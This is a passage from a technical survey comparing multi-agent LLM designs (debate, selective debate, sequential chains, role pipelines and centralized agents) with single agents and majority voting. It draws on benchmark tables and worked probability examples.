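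Agents also tend to accept an argument before they have checked it. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) stopped agents right after they read their peers' messages and made them choose an answer. When a Qwen3.5-9B agent went on to change its answer, this early choice already matched the new answer 65.4 percent of the time, compared with 22.3 percent when agents revised alone. Much of the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers' messages may therefore justify a choice it has already made. Debate beat a vote over the first answers by at most about one point, and it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than revising alone, depending on the model.

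Accuracy fell when He and colleagues asked a language model to read the debate logs and decide whether to overrule the majority. A small statistical classifier did better, using 22 features such as whether the dissenter had kept its position and whether it had raised new arguments. Of the classifier's reversals that changed whether the final answer was right, 81.2 percent corrected a wrong answer. But its threshold was chosen to give the best result on each benchmark, so it would probably do worse on new questions.

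### Training models to debate

If agents don't judge arguments well enough, developers can train them to. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, start from the constant-belief model and let each agent add its own assessment after reading the others. Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer and m the total number of counts that its assessment adds. If the assessment gives the right answer an average of mp + δ counts, the expected new belief is

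p + δ / (A + C),

where A is the agent's previous total count and C is everything it adds in that round. Belief stays constant on average when δ is zero. In the earlier example, an agent with 3 of its 5 counts on the right answer still had a belief of 0.6 after reading three right and two wrong answers. If its assessment also adds 1.6 counts to the right answer and 0.4 to wrong ones, its belief rises to 7.6/12, or 0.633. Each further round adds less because the total keeps growing.

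The training method aims to increase δ. The model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem. The software then shows it two of them in random order, one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and the model answers again. Both the first solutions and the new answers earn a reward of +1 if right and −1 if wrong. Liu and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, which rewards only first solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B, with five agents and one revision.

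| | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, vote over 5 | 86.6 | 79.0 | 28.0 | 23.3 |
| Ordinary training, debate | 85.3 | 77.5 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| Debate training, vote over 5 | 88.0 | 80.0 | 33.3 | 25.6 |
| Debate training, debate | 88.2 | 88.0 | 37.9 | 32.2 |
| Debate training, vote over 32 | – | 93.6 | 43.4 | 34.4 |

After ordinary training, debate lowered three of the four scores. After debate training, it raised the scores on both AIME exams and on AMC 2023, another high-school competition, by 4.6 to 8 points. The MATH500 score barely changed, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B, debate lowered it by about a point even after debate training. The gain on AIME 2024 is between one and two problems out of 30, though this is an average over five runs.

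The debate makes ten calls and the five-sample vote only five, so these gains could come partly from the extra computation. A ten-sample vote would be a fairer baseline, and its score would probably fall between those of the five-sample and 32-sample votes. The debate scores also fall in that range, so the experiment can't show whether trained debaters beat a vote that uses the same number of calls. Training also helps when the agents exchange no messages, raising the average accuracy of a single answer from 52.7 to 56.3 percent over the four benchmarks.

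### Arguments that a program can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If four agents say that 8,051 is prime and the fifth writes 83 × 97 = 8,051, one multiplication proves the fifth right. A vote would return the wrong answer, but a debate can return the right one even if the other four could never have found the factors.

Programs allow this kind of proof more often than word problems do. In the earlier task about the second-largest distinct value in a list, suppose four agents submit the program that doesn't remove duplicates, and a fifth points out that [4, 9, 9] should give 4. The others can run their own program, see that it returns 9, and correct it. They only need to agree on what the task requires, not judge whose explanation sounds better.

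A vote on the programs' behavior would select the wrong program here, since four of the five make the same mistake. But a single agent that writes its own tests and repairs its own program might still find the error. A coding debate would therefore have to beat both the vote and the single agent, with the same budget for tokens and program runs.

There is little controlled evidence on this point. In tests by Fu and colleagues, debate's lead on HumanEval was only over a single agent. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* lists code generation among its untested tasks, and Liu and colleagues evaluated only mathematics.

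In a related experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and review each other's findings (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's findings were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token, so the team's advantage came largely from its freedom to choose where to look. The experiment is also weak evidence about debating one program, because the agents were searching for many separate flaws.

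### Agents that hold different facts

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives forecasting agents different evidence so that their errors are less alike. It cites an argument from information theory that a closed discussion can't add information about the right answer. This matters less for a mathematics problem, because the problem text already determines the answer and the agents only need to reason correctly. But when the facts are spread over several agents, an agent can't get the others' facts by reasoning, so they have to communicate.

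Anthropic tested whether agents pass on facts that only they know. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favored the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these favored the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Without discussion, a vote should nearly always pick the worse option, because each agent sees mostly misleading evidence.

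Over 400 trials per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other Claude models did so in 17 to 36 percent of trials, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The groups failed because their members either didn't mention what only they knew or gave in once the others agreed.

When the facts are split among agents, discussion can help in a way that a vote can't, but putting all the facts in one context works even better. A debate is worth considering when that is impossible, for example because the material is too long for one context or some agents aren't allowed to share their sources.

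### Debating only some questions

Because debate helps on few questions, a system can try to identify them in advance. This is called selective debate:

1. The system draws one answer, or a few independent ones.
2. It measures how doubtful the result is, from the disagreement among the answers or from signs of low confidence.
3. If there is little doubt, it returns the answer, or the majority answer if there are several.
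4. Otherwise, it starts a debate.

A second rule can end the debate early. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two different models debate the open questions. If they keep switching to each other's answers, the system stops the debate and passes the question to a further stage.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* tests disagreement as the signal for starting a debate. It measures disagreement by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each answer's share of the votes. With three answers, entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.92 if two agree and 1.58 if all differ. The rule starts a debate when entropy is above 1, which happens only when all three answers differ. The experiments used 300 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages. The table shows how many votes debate would have corrected or spoiled.

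| Three first answers | Llama 3.1 8B: questions | Corrected | Spoiled | Ministral 3 8B: questions | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 | 98 | 5 | 8 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 | 109 | 8 | 16 |
| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 | 93 | 14 | 9 |

With Llama, when all three first answers differed, debate changed the result from right to wrong on only two questions. This is partly because the vote was right on only about 12 of those 74 questions, so debate had few right answers to change. But 31 of the 47 questions on which debate helped were ones where at least two first answers agreed. All three agreed on 17 of those 31, although the abstract describes all 31 as unanimous. Running a debate only when all three answers differ would therefore do little harm, but it would miss most of the questions where debate helps.

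The rule scored 45.0 percent with Llama, compared with 43.7 percent for always debating and 40.3 percent for always voting. With Ministral, it scored 50.7 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for always voting. Neither gain over the better fixed method is statistically significant. A perfect choice between voting and debating would have scored 56 percent with Llama and 58 percent with Ministral.

Asking the model to doubt itself did not help find the hidden cases. On the 127 questions where Llama's three answers agreed, it was asked to give one reason its answer might be wrong and to decide whether to keep or change it. It changed every answer, including the 66 that were right. The wording of the request may have caused this.

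On 150 GSM8K problems with Llama, debate scored 60.7 percent and voting scored 83.3 percent, so there was little to gain from triggering a debate. The debaters' first answers were limited to 192 tokens, compared with 320 for each voter, which may explain some of the gap.

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) uses a richer signal. One agent writes an answer, argues for an alternative and states its confidence in both. A small neural network then uses 41 features of this text, such as hedging words and sentence structure, to decide whether to start a debate among three agents. The network was trained on two datasets that were not among the test benchmarks.

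With Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K, a single answer scored 71.3 percent, a vote over five answers scored 74.5, and full debate, on every question, scored 76.4. Selective debate scored 84.8 percent and used 1,025 tokens per question, less than a third as many as either the vote or full debate. The network started a debate on 22 percent of the questions, including most of those that debate corrected and few of those where debate changed a right answer to a wrong one. On MMLU, the network selected only about half of the questions that debate could correct, and selective debate scored slightly below full debate.

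The vote may have been an unusually weak baseline. The default temperature was 0, and if the vote also used it, its five answers would have been nearly identical. A single-answer score of 71.3 percent is also low for this model on such easy problems. If some answers were cut off at the 512-token limit, the network could have learned to detect unfinished text, which is much easier than detecting a wrong argument.

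An example with 100 questions shows how much the rule for triggering a debate matters. The figures are rounded from Fan and colleagues' GSM8K results. The first answer and the debate are both right on 57 questions and both wrong on 10. Debate corrects 19 wrong first answers and changes 14 correct ones to wrong. A first answer uses 600 tokens and a debate uses 3,400.

| Trigger | Debates | Corrected | Spoiled | Right answers | Tokens per question |
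|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never debate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 600 |
| Always debate | 100 | 19 | 14 | 76 | 3,400 |
| Random choice | 22 | about 4 | about 3 | about 72 | 1,348 |
| Moderately accurate | 22 | 8 | 3 | 76 | 1,348 |
| Very accurate | 22 | 16 | 3 | 84 | 1,348 |
| Perfect | 19 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 1,246 |

Three of these triggers start the same number of debates and use the same number of tokens, but the best gets 12 more questions right than the worst. The moderately accurate trigger matches the accuracy of full debate with 60 percent fewer tokens. A random trigger saves no tokens, because it would have to debate every question to get 76 right, and the first answers would then raise the total to 4,000 tokens per question.

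The first stage can also use as many tokens as skipping debates saves. If the system draws three answers to measure disagreement, it uses 1,800 tokens per question before any debate starts. Unless the debate reuses those answers as its round zero, the system saves tokens only if it debates fewer than 47 of the 100 questions.

When a trigger flags a doubtful question, the system could use the 3,400 tokens that a debate takes in this example to draw five more independent answers and take a vote instead. Neither Fan and colleagues nor *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* compared selective debate with selective voting, so the gains they report may come from using more tokens on doubtful questions rather than from the exchange of arguments.

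## Passing work along a sequential chain

In a sequential chain, agents work in a fixed order and each starts from what the earlier ones have written, whereas debaters answer the same question at the same time and then compare solutions. Papers use "sequential" for three designs, which fail in different ways.

### Planned chains, revision chains and role pipelines

In a planned chain, a planner splits the problem into ordered steps and a separate agent carries out each step. In a revision chain, each agent receives the whole problem and all earlier answers, then writes its own complete answer. In a role pipeline, which imitates a software team, one agent writes a specification, another writes the program and another writes the tests. If a test fails, the program goes back for repair.

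In the chain that worked on the baker's rolls, agent 2 told the next agent that 54 rolls were left at noon instead of 18, and the final answer was 49. The prompts in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* show how such a mistake can reach the final answer in a planned chain. Each step agent sees the question, the whole plan and the outputs so far. An aggregator agent then combines the outputs into one answer.

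The third agent could notice that 54 is the number sold, but its prompt limits it to its assigned step, and the aggregator is instructed not to solve the question itself. An agent that follows these instructions passes the mistake on.

Splitting the work does not add errors by itself. If each of three steps is right with probability 0.95, all three are right with probability 0.857, whether one agent performs them or three. A planned chain does worse than one agent if the messages leave out something the next step needs, and better if a later agent catches mistakes that the agent who made them would miss.

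In a revision chain, any agent can repair the whole solution, but it can also spoil it. Suppose each agent corrects a fraction c of the wrong answers it receives and corrupts a fraction d of the right ones. If one agent is right with probability p, the next is right with probability

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c.

If the first agent is right with probability p = 0.6, and each later agent corrects a wrong answer with probability c = 0.3 and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability d = 0.05, accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.69, 0.75 and 0.79 over four agents. In longer chains it levels off at c/(c + d), or about 0.86. If d is also 0.3, accuracy falls to 0.54 at the second agent and approaches 0.5 as the chain gets longer.

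### One agent against five teams on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five teams, one of them a planned chain, all under the same limit on thinking tokens. The multi-hop questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue and require linking several facts. The published prompts contain no source documents, so the models apparently answered from memory. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over both benchmarks and four models (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

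| Limit on thinking tokens | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Planned chain | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Four roles in parallel | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Separate subtasks in parallel | 32.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Independent answers, chosen by a judge | 28.0 | 31.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

The single agent leads from 500 tokens up, although several teams nearly catch up at 10,000. The chain stays further behind, gaining only 2.3 points over the whole token range. The comparison does not include majority voting, because a judge picks among the independent answers.

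The systems had the same token limits but used different numbers of tokens. With a limit of 10,000 on FRAMES, Qwen used about 1,300 thinking tokens as a single agent, 1,800 as a chain and 4,100 in debate, and scored 26.3, 25.8 and 24.0 percent respectively. Debate's strong average at this limit may therefore be partly due to the extra tokens.

With a 100-token thinking limit, the single agent trails the chain mainly because of the Gemini results. The chain led by an average of 12.7 points with the two Gemini models and 2 points with the other two. Google's interface treats the thinking limit as a guide, so Gemini can exceed it. On FRAMES, under the 100-token limit, the reported thinking-token count for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 281 as a chain and 84 as a single agent.

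It is also unclear how many thinking tokens Gemini uses in total. On MuSiQue, with a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, the reported count for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent averaged 1,687, but the displayed text came to about 359 tokens. Tran and Kiela suggest that the reported count may include reasoning that the interface does not show. The chain used almost the same number of tokens as the single agent by the reported counts, but 2.7 times as many by the displayed text. The single agent still scored 33.8 percent and the chain 28.5 percent, so a smaller budget does not explain the chain's lower score.

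Without any limit, the single agent's lead on MuSiQue nearly disappears for four of the five Gemini versions tested. It was 0.2 or 0.3 points with each of those four and 3.9 points with Gemini 2 Flash.

On 1,175 MuSiQue questions at the 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the chain got wrong, while the chain correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The paired test statistic is 52/√196 = 3.7, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The chain mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities in its reasoning as the single agent did. The analysis suggests that this sometimes helped the chain find an answer the single agent missed, but also led it to overlook conditions in the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning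 but not in its final answer.

However, the displayed reasoning is an incomplete record. It contained the correct answer for only 41.7 percent of the 72 questions that the chain alone got right.

### When corrupted reasoning favors the chain

Tran and Kiela also tested whether a chain is better at handling errors in the context. They had Qwen generate up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning, replaced some with random tokens, and had it answer from the altered text. The table shows percent accuracy on MuSiQue.

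| Thinking tokens replaced | Single agent | Planned chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The chain also overtook the single agent, 23.1 to 22.0 percent, when a blank marker replaced 70 percent of the tokens. The single agent stayed ahead in two milder treatments, one that deleted tokens and one that added irrelevant sentences, even at their highest levels.

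The corruption test is weak evidence about how these systems handle long or confusing inputs, because it altered only the model's own reasoning and left the question intact. The chain scored almost the same with 70 percent of its reasoning destroyed as with none. The scores at 70 percent nearly match those under the 100-token limit, where the single agent scored 20.0 percent and the chain 22.0. Heavy corruption may have left both systems with no usable reasoning.

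### What the information argument proves

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to outperform a team. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages the team derives from C.

1. The agents that write M know nothing about Y beyond what C contains.
2. Processing cannot create information. Therefore I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality.
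3. A reader of C can first write M and then do whatever a reader of M would do. The best possible reader of C is therefore wrong no more often than the best possible reader of M.
4. So a single agent with C does at least as well as a team that works from M.

The first three steps are sound, but the fourth holds only if the single agent is the best possible reader. A language model isn't, because it can overlook a fact in its context or make a mistake in a long calculation. To imitate a team, it would also have to do all the team's work itself, and the proof doesn't include a token budget. Tran and Kiela accept part of this, noting that if a model can use only a degraded version of C, the inequality no longer rules out a win for the team.

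The argument is even weaker in mathematics, where the question already determines the answer. As long as the team's agents can also read the question, I(Y; C) and I(Y; M) are equal, so the inequality gives neither system an advantage. The difficulty for a real model is computing the answer. If one agent reports that 18 rolls are left at noon, the next agent gains no new information in this technical sense, but it has two fewer calculations to do.

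Tran and Kiela's own chain doesn't fit the argument closely either, because every step agent and the aggregator can read the original question. Later agents lack only the reasoning that earlier agents left out of their outputs.

Leaving out reasoning can also help. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, argue that a short message spares the next agent irrelevant or misleading text. They write the gain from one handoff as

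H(F | m) − βΔ,

where F is the full record of an agent's work and m the message it passes on. H(F | m) is the amount of information that the message leaves out, Δ is the part of it that the next step needs, and β is a weight that grows with the model's ability. The formula counts everything left out as a benefit, even if it would have done no harm, because the theory assumes from the start that shorter messages are better. It therefore identifies the two effects but can't tell a designer how large they are.

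Their experiments separate the effect of the plan from that of the messages by comparing a single agent, a single agent that follows the planner's steps in one context, and a chain of agents that follows the same steps but passes on short messages. In 18 comparisons on household, shopping, office, search and travel tasks, short messages helped when they kept nearly everything the next agent needed, especially with weaker models. When the messages left out relevant facts, they helped less or hurt performance, especially with stronger models.

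### Averaging several agents at every step

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) models a chain in which each agent updates a number and passes it on. Each update is correct except for a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Errors from different steps partly cancel out, so the typical accumulated error after t steps is about σ√t. The sum of these accumulated errors over T steps grows in proportion to σT^(3/2).

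If k agents carry out each step and the system averages their results, the error per step falls from σ to σ/√k. The accumulated error falls by the same factor, so using four agents per step halves it.

To test this, Parks and Alharthi had Qwen2.5-7B update a record 12 times according to invented rules. The record holds a number, a letter (A or B) and a level from 1 to 9. With one agent per step, the accumulated error averaged 2,094. It fell to 1,184 when four agents made proposals and a judge decided, and to 1,241 when four agents read each other's proposals, revised and voted. The error with one agent was therefore 1.77 and 1.69 times the error with the other two designs, instead of the predicted 2. With 100 trials per design, both ratios are within sampling error of 2.

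The experiment is a loose test of the model because neither team averaged its results. One team had a judge that could do its own calculation, and the other used a majority vote. The model also assumes that the update rule doesn't amplify errors, but one of the rules multiplies the number by 1.25. A small error can also become a large one if it puts the number on the wrong side of 70, because that changes the letter and therefore the next multiplier. The single chain's error averaged about 175 per step, although a correct number stays below 120 once it has fallen below 70. Many of these errors were therefore probably due to misapplied rules rather than the small deviations that the model describes.

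The task is also quite artificial. Each agent sees only the current record and the rules, and few mathematics problems consist of applying the same arbitrary rules 12 times. The teams used far more computation than the chain. The judge's team made 60 model calls and the voting team made 96, compared with 12 for the chain.

Agents that share a model often make the same errors, which weakens the effect. As in a vote, k agents then count as n_eff independent ones, and the improvement factor falls from √k to √n_eff. Given the error correlations that Nguyen and colleagues measured, four agents would improve the result by a factor of only 1.4 on GSM8K and 1.15 on MATH500.

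In a word problem, voting on an intermediate result makes more sense than averaging it. If four agents report 18, 18, 18 and 54 rolls left at noon, voting gives 18, while averaging gives a useless 27. Voting at every step can also beat voting at the end. Suppose a problem has three steps and each agent gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. One solution is right with probability 0.729, and a majority vote over three complete solutions is right with probability 0.82. If three agents vote after each step, all three steps are right with probability 0.92, for the same amount of work.

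The agents at a step can vote without talking to each other, but they need a shared plan so that they all calculate the same quantity. A vote also can't help if most of them misread "three quarters" in the same way.

### Roles and feedback in competition mathematics

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested whether dividing the work helps in mathematics. Three copies of one model worked in sequence on competition problems from Omni-MATH, for up to six passes. In one team, they acted as planner, executor and reviewer, and the planner was told not to calculate or answer. In the other, all three were told to continue the work and give their current best answer, so this team worked much like a revision chain. All three agents in the team without roles gave an answer of their own in 88 to 97 percent of first passes, depending on the model, compared with at most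 12 percent for the team with roles.

The division of labor did not make the first submitted answer more accurate. For gemma-4-31B, about 80 percent of first answers were right both with and without roles. Llama-3.3-70B also did about equally well either way, and gpt-oss-120b did five points better without roles.

The teams then differed in how often they repaired wrong answers. Whenever the third agent approved an answer, an evaluator that knew the solution marked it right or wrong and gave a hint if it was wrong. With gemma-4, the team without roles repaired 60.9 percent of its wrong first answers and finished at 92.1 percent accuracy, while the team with roles repaired 22.2 percent and finished at 84.6 percent.

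The main reason was that the reviewer often withheld approval. On problems where the first answer was wrong, the team with roles submitted 1.27 answers on average, compared with 3.20 for the other team. When Yang and colleagues submitted the answer after every pass, whether or not the reviewer approved, the team with roles repaired 61.3 percent on a subset of 400 problems, up from 19.8 percent.

Most of the corrections depended on feedback from the evaluator. When it gave none, the gemma-4 team without roles corrected only 5.1 percent of its wrong answers and usually repeated the same wrong answer. A team solving a new problem has no such evaluator. The final scores are also closer to pass@k than to pass@1, because a team could keep submitting answers until one was correct.

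### How much of a coding pipeline's gain comes from tests

In programming, a team of agents can get useful feedback without knowing the solution by compiling its code and running its own tests. MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, popularized pipelines whose agents have job titles from a software company. Both are now mainly of historical interest because the models of that time were much weaker.

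Later pipelines rely more on running the code. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes AgentCoder as having a programmer, a test designer and an agent that runs the tests. *ExecuGraph* (2026) chooses each next step using only the results of running the code, not the agents' own assessments.

Some experiments suggest that tests account for much of a pipeline's success. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) describes a pipeline that translates whole projects into another programming language. Removing the agent that runs tests and reports errors lowered the pipeline's test results by 30.3 percent, more than removing any other agent did.

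Reviewing code does not replace running it. *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (2026) tested a pipeline that repeatedly reviewed its own work but never used a compiler. The pipeline could fill in missing requirements, but it had no systematic way to find missing imports or calls to nonexistent functions.

*AgentModernize* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its pipeline rewrites old business software by extracting the rules the software follows and then generating new code. On eight programs, the average score was 12.4 percent for a single prompt, 23.8 percent for the pipeline without feedback and 23.0 percent with it. The earlier stages therefore produced the whole average gain.

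That average combines large changes in both directions. Feedback raised three programs from zero to between 25 and 53 percent, but another fell from 75.8 to 12.1 percent because the repairs introduced new errors. Keeping the best version instead of the latest would prevent such losses. Eight programs are too few to reliably estimate how much feedback helps in general. The single prompt also used fewer model calls, so part of the pipeline's lead could come from extra computation.

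Handoffs can cause errors that tests have to catch. In *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025), plans from MetaGPT were often too abstract for the coding agent to interpret. An added agent explained the plan to the coder and checked the code against it. The check alone provided about 40 percent of the full method's improvement.

### One agent that plays every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* argues that separate agents may be unnecessary when they all use the same model. This argument is the basis for the baseline in which one model plays every role. If one agent receives each role's prompt in turn, along with the text the separate agent would have seen, its next-token probabilities match that agent's. With the same sampling, it produces the same work. Separate agents can make a difference only if they use different models or see different parts of the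 record.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tested this with AFlow and OneFlow, two workflows designed by automatic search. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results in percent. In the single-agent versions, one model kept the whole conversation in its context, so it had more information than the separate agents did.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90.3 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 50.9 |
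| AFlow, separate agents | 90.1 | 78.8 | 93.6 | 55.6 |
| AFlow, one agent | 91.1 | 78.8 | 92.9 | 53.8 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 91.6 | 81.1 | 93.0 | 53.4 |
| OneFlow, one agent | 92.1 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 54.1 |

A single agent matched or slightly beat the separate agents on both coding benchmarks. The separate agents' largest lead was 1.8 points, on MATH. The workflows raised MBPP scores by 5.5 to 8.1 points over a single answer, so the instructions or the extra calls helped even though separating the agents did not. The single-agent versions were also estimated to cost up to 39 percent less, assuming ideal prompt caching.

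With the open model Qwen3-8B, a single agent following AFlow scored 90.5 percent on HumanEval, compared with 86.8 percent for separate agents, a difference of about six problems out of 164. With OneFlow, the difference was only 0.4 points. Seeing the whole record may help, but the evidence is weak.

Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, reached a similar conclusion on simulated household tasks. They gave a team of planner, executor and critic as many model calls for improving its prompts as they gave a single agent. The team then completed 76.9 percent of 134 tasks and the single agent 75.4 percent, a difference well within the noise, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The prompt search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and nearly all of the improvement came from the executor's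 prompt.

Comparisons of complete coding systems also tend to favor a single agent, but they are harder to interpret. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that single-agent frameworks produced much more executable code than multi-agent ones when building software. The frameworks also differ in their prompts and tools, so the number of agents may not explain the difference.

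*PDDLCoder* (2026) compares two versions of an agent with the same tools for writing code in PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. The first version chose when to check the code or test a plan, while the second had to use the tools in a fixed order, with up to five rounds of repair and between 10 and 102 model calls. The fixed order gave worse results in every domain tested.

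## Coordinating through a central agent, with and without peer links

In a centralized system, one agent can decide during the run who does what, send work back or stop, whereas a planned chain fixes the order of work in advance. Researchers use the term "centralized" for systems whose central agents do quite different jobs, which explains much of the disagreement between their results.

### Merging answers, dividing work and checking it

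A central agent that merges answers replaces the vote by receiving several solutions to the same question and returning one. In the earlier example of five independent answers, each right with probability 0.7, the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time, and at least one answer is right 99.8 percent of the time. The central agent could therefore do much better than the vote, but to beat it at all, the agent must return a right answer in more than about 84 percent of the cases where at least one answer is right. If it is no more accurate than the other agents and trusts its own solution, the system is right 70 percent of the time. No later step corrects the central agent's mistakes, whereas a majority vote can override a mistake by one member.

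When a central agent delegates, it gives each worker a different part of the task. The workers can then run at the same time, and each worker's context holds only what its part requires. However, the parts may not fit together. In an online shop, one agent's server may send prices in cents while another agent's page reads them as dollars, so both parts pass their own tests but the shop shows the wrong price. Suppose a task has three parts and a single agent gets each right with probability 0.9, or all three with probability 0.729. If the central agent assembles the parts correctly 95 percent of the time, the workers must get each part right with probability 0.916 for the team to match the single agent. The workers therefore need to be slightly more accurate on each part than the single agent, unless the aim is only to save time.

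The central agent's third job is to check work before passing it on. Suppose a worker is right with probability 0.8. The central agent sends back 60 percent of the wrong outputs and 5 percent of the right ones, and the worker redoes them with the same chance of success. The central agent then accepts right work in 76 percent of cases and rejects work in 16 percent, so the final accuracy is 0.76 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.888. Accuracy would stay at 0.8 if the central agent rejected right and wrong work equally often, or if workers who misread the problem misread it the same way again.

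In the centralized debate that Choi and colleagues tested, every agent tried the full question before the central agent merged their answers. The system scored 21 points lower on GSM8K than a vote, which already merges numerical answers well. School word problems like these also have little work to divide among agents. Kim and colleagues got their best centralized result on financial research, where the central agent divided the sources among three workers and combined their findings into a report, a kind of output that can't be put to a vote.

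### Five architectures on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared 180 configurations on four benchmarks in December 2025, then added two coding benchmarks in 2026, bringing the total to 260 configurations. A configuration is one model in one architecture on one benchmark. They tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five architectures are a single agent, independent agents, debate (which they call decentralized), centralized and hybrid. All five used the same tools and task instructions.

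The table shows average success rates in percent. Finance Agent has 50 questions for a junior analyst, Workbench has 100 office tasks, and PlanCraft has 100 tasks that each require making an item in Minecraft. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as configuring a network. The whole numbers are calculated from rounded percentage changes.

| | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Centralized | Hybrid |
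|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9 | 55 | 60.9 | 63.1 | 60.4 |
| Workbench | 62.9 | 56 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| PlanCraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 33.2 | 28.2 | 34.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4 | 35.0 | 32.2 | 27.8 | 29.4 |

On the sixth benchmark, the web-search test BrowseComp-Plus, the single agent scored 31.8 percent, the centralized system 31.9 percent and the debate system 34.7 percent. Across all benchmarks and team architectures, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3 percent, and individual results ranged from −70 to +81 percent.

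Individual runs suggest why a central agent nearly doubled the score on Finance Agent and halved it on PlanCraft. In one financial task, the single agent searched for merger news, then looked through company filings, and spent its third to seventh turns following one lead after another without researching broadly enough. The central agent gave news and regulation to one worker, filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, and none of them had to wait for the others.

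In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. But looking up a recipe takes a single step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had any real work, while the other two produced messages for the team to read.

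Kim and colleagues also give each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and suggest that teams stop improving results above about 0.40. That threshold can't explain the contrast between Finance Agent and PlanCraft, which score 0.407 and 0.419. The score is partly circular, because it includes how much performance teams lost on the benchmark. Dependence between a task's parts fits the results better, but a developer has to judge it from the task.

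Even on Finance Agent, much of the gain doesn't require a central agent. Independent agents raised the score by about 20 points and the centralized system by 28, so agents that exchanged no messages while working achieved about 70 percent of the improvement. Several agents searching separately find more than a single agent does. The remaining eight points could come from the central agent's division of the work, its checks or the additional turns its team took.

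A smaller test compared giving the stronger model to the central agent with giving it to the workers. On BrowseComp-Plus, teams with a weak central agent and strong workers scored 21 percent with OpenAI's models, 42 percent with Anthropic's and 23 percent with Google's. Teams with a strong central agent and weak workers scored 19, 37 and 18 percent. Each gap is only two to five questions out of 100, but strong workers did better in all three cases. A plausible explanation is that when the workers do the searching, the central agent can only combine what they find. A central agent that merges competing answers would probably need the stronger model itself, since it has to recognize the right answer.

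### What peer links add to a central agent

In a purely centralized system, a question from one worker to another must go through the central agent, which takes two messages and fills the central agent's context with details it may not need. A peer link lets the agent building the shop's page ask the agent building the server directly how it formats prices. But the number of possible links grows quickly. Five workers have five links to the central agent and ten possible links among themselves. The central agent can also miss an error when workers agree directly, as when two agents settled on 49 rolls before reporting.

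Developers using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code can choose between the two designs. A subagent, which another agent starts for part of a task, works in its own context and returns its results to the main agent. Separate sessions can also message each other.

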